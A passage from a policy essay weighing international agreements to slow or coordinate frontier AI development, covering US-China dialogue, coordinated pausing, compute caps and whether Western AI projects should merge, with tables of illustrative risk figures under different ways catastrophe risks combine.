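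Chinese commentators have already raised this objection. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the pacing proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Yet Chinese authorities have also expressed concern about losing control of AI. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) includes preventing loss of control among its principles. A government can hold both views, as in a stag hunt, where each side fears the catastrophe but still refuses to slow down if it suspects that the other's proposal is a trick.

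The United States may also not need China's agreement yet. In *America First*, mtslive points out that the case for global coordination assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. Suppose China is nine months behind and keeps its present speed. If American developers slowed to half speed, China would take eighteen months to catch up, and American developers would have spent nine extra months on the same progress. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers learn from the leaders, as the makers of open models do. The people who most fear a Chinese victory therefore need to say how large they think the lead is.

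After a summit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack and help both repair a flaw their systems share. But neither government can use it to check whether the other has slowed down, so it doesn't provide the evidence that restraint in a stag hunt requires.

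### Which agreement fits which rule?

Under the weakest-link rule, an agreement has to bind the least careful project, whichever country it is in. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, argues on similar grounds that coordination among democracies isn't enough. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body that would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems and be seen as legitimate beyond any one coalition. Such a body would take years to create, and the states with the loosest standards would have the most reason to stay out.

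A pact between the leading developers is easier to negotiate. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer pause certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers would then pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Nobody in the scheme would gain a lead from the discovery of a danger in a rival's model, because they would all pause.

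To compare the two approaches with invented figures, suppose that two leading projects each have a 10% risk and a 40% chance of finishing first, and that two lagging projects each have a 20% risk and a 10% chance. The leaders could agree to halve their own risk, or a universal standard could lower each lagging project's risk to 10%. Suppose also that neither agreement changes any project's chance of finishing first.

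| How the risks combine | No agreement | Leaders halve their risk | Laggards meet the 10% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Any failure is enough, independent | 48% | 42% | 34% |
| First-system | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Best-shot, independent | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The leaders' pact is the better of the two only under the first-system rule. Even under that rule, if the pact slowed the leaders so much that each project had a 25% chance of winning, the risk would be 12.5%, slightly higher than with no agreement. Leaders therefore have a reason to agree on how much of their lead to give up, as well as on how safe to be.

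If risks add up, governments can also limit total dangerous activity, for example by capping the computing power that developers use for frontier training. It then matters less who cuts back, and developers could even trade their allowances, as companies trade pollution permits. Trading would backfire if the most reckless developers bought most of the allowances. Where harm builds up to an unknown threshold, the experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the parties would agree on an ambitious total and then fail to keep to it.

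Amodei's legislative proposals combine several of these approaches, including testing and audits, which work as a minimum standard, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also treats the pace of research and the release of dangerous models as separate problems, and it plans a policy framework on pace by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Using several kinds of agreement at once makes sense if different hazards follow different rules. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which Anthropic and other leading companies signed in September, is closer to a leaders' pact. It is voluntary and covers only those who choose to sign.

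### One Western project or several?

Under the best-shot rule, the natural agreement is for rivals to share one safe project. Some people want to merge the Western projects, either for this reason or to end the race between them. Davidson and Hadshar found the overall effect of merging very unclear, and much of the disagreement depends on how safe the merged project would have to be.

Suppose two Western projects each carry a 10% risk and a Chinese project carries a 20% risk. All three are equally likely to finish first, and their failures are independent. A merged project has its members' combined chance of finishing first. The table shows the highest risk a merged project could carry without making the world more dangerous.

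| How the risks combine | The two Western projects merge | All three merge |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 20% | 20% |
| Any failure is enough, independent | 19% | 35% |
| First-system | 10% | 13% |
| Best-shot | 1% | 0.2% |

If any one project's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the merged Western project can be almost twice as dangerous as each of its members was without raising the total risk, because the merger replaces two sources of risk with one. Under the first-system rule, it has to be at least as safe as they were. Merging would probably make it safer, since the two would no longer have to hurry to beat each other, though they might still hurry to beat China. Under the best-shot rule, it has to be ten times as safe, because the world has lost a backup. Under the weakest-link rule, a Western merger can't lower the risk at all while the Chinese project continues.

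A merger with China gives the world more room for error under the first-system rule, or if any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is also the only merger that helps under the weakest-link rule, because it includes the most dangerous project. It is harder to justify than a Western merger only under the best-shot rule.

None of these thresholds accounts for the danger that most troubles Davidson and Hadshar, which is that a single project might carry less risk of catastrophe than several and still give the few people who run it more power than anyone should have.
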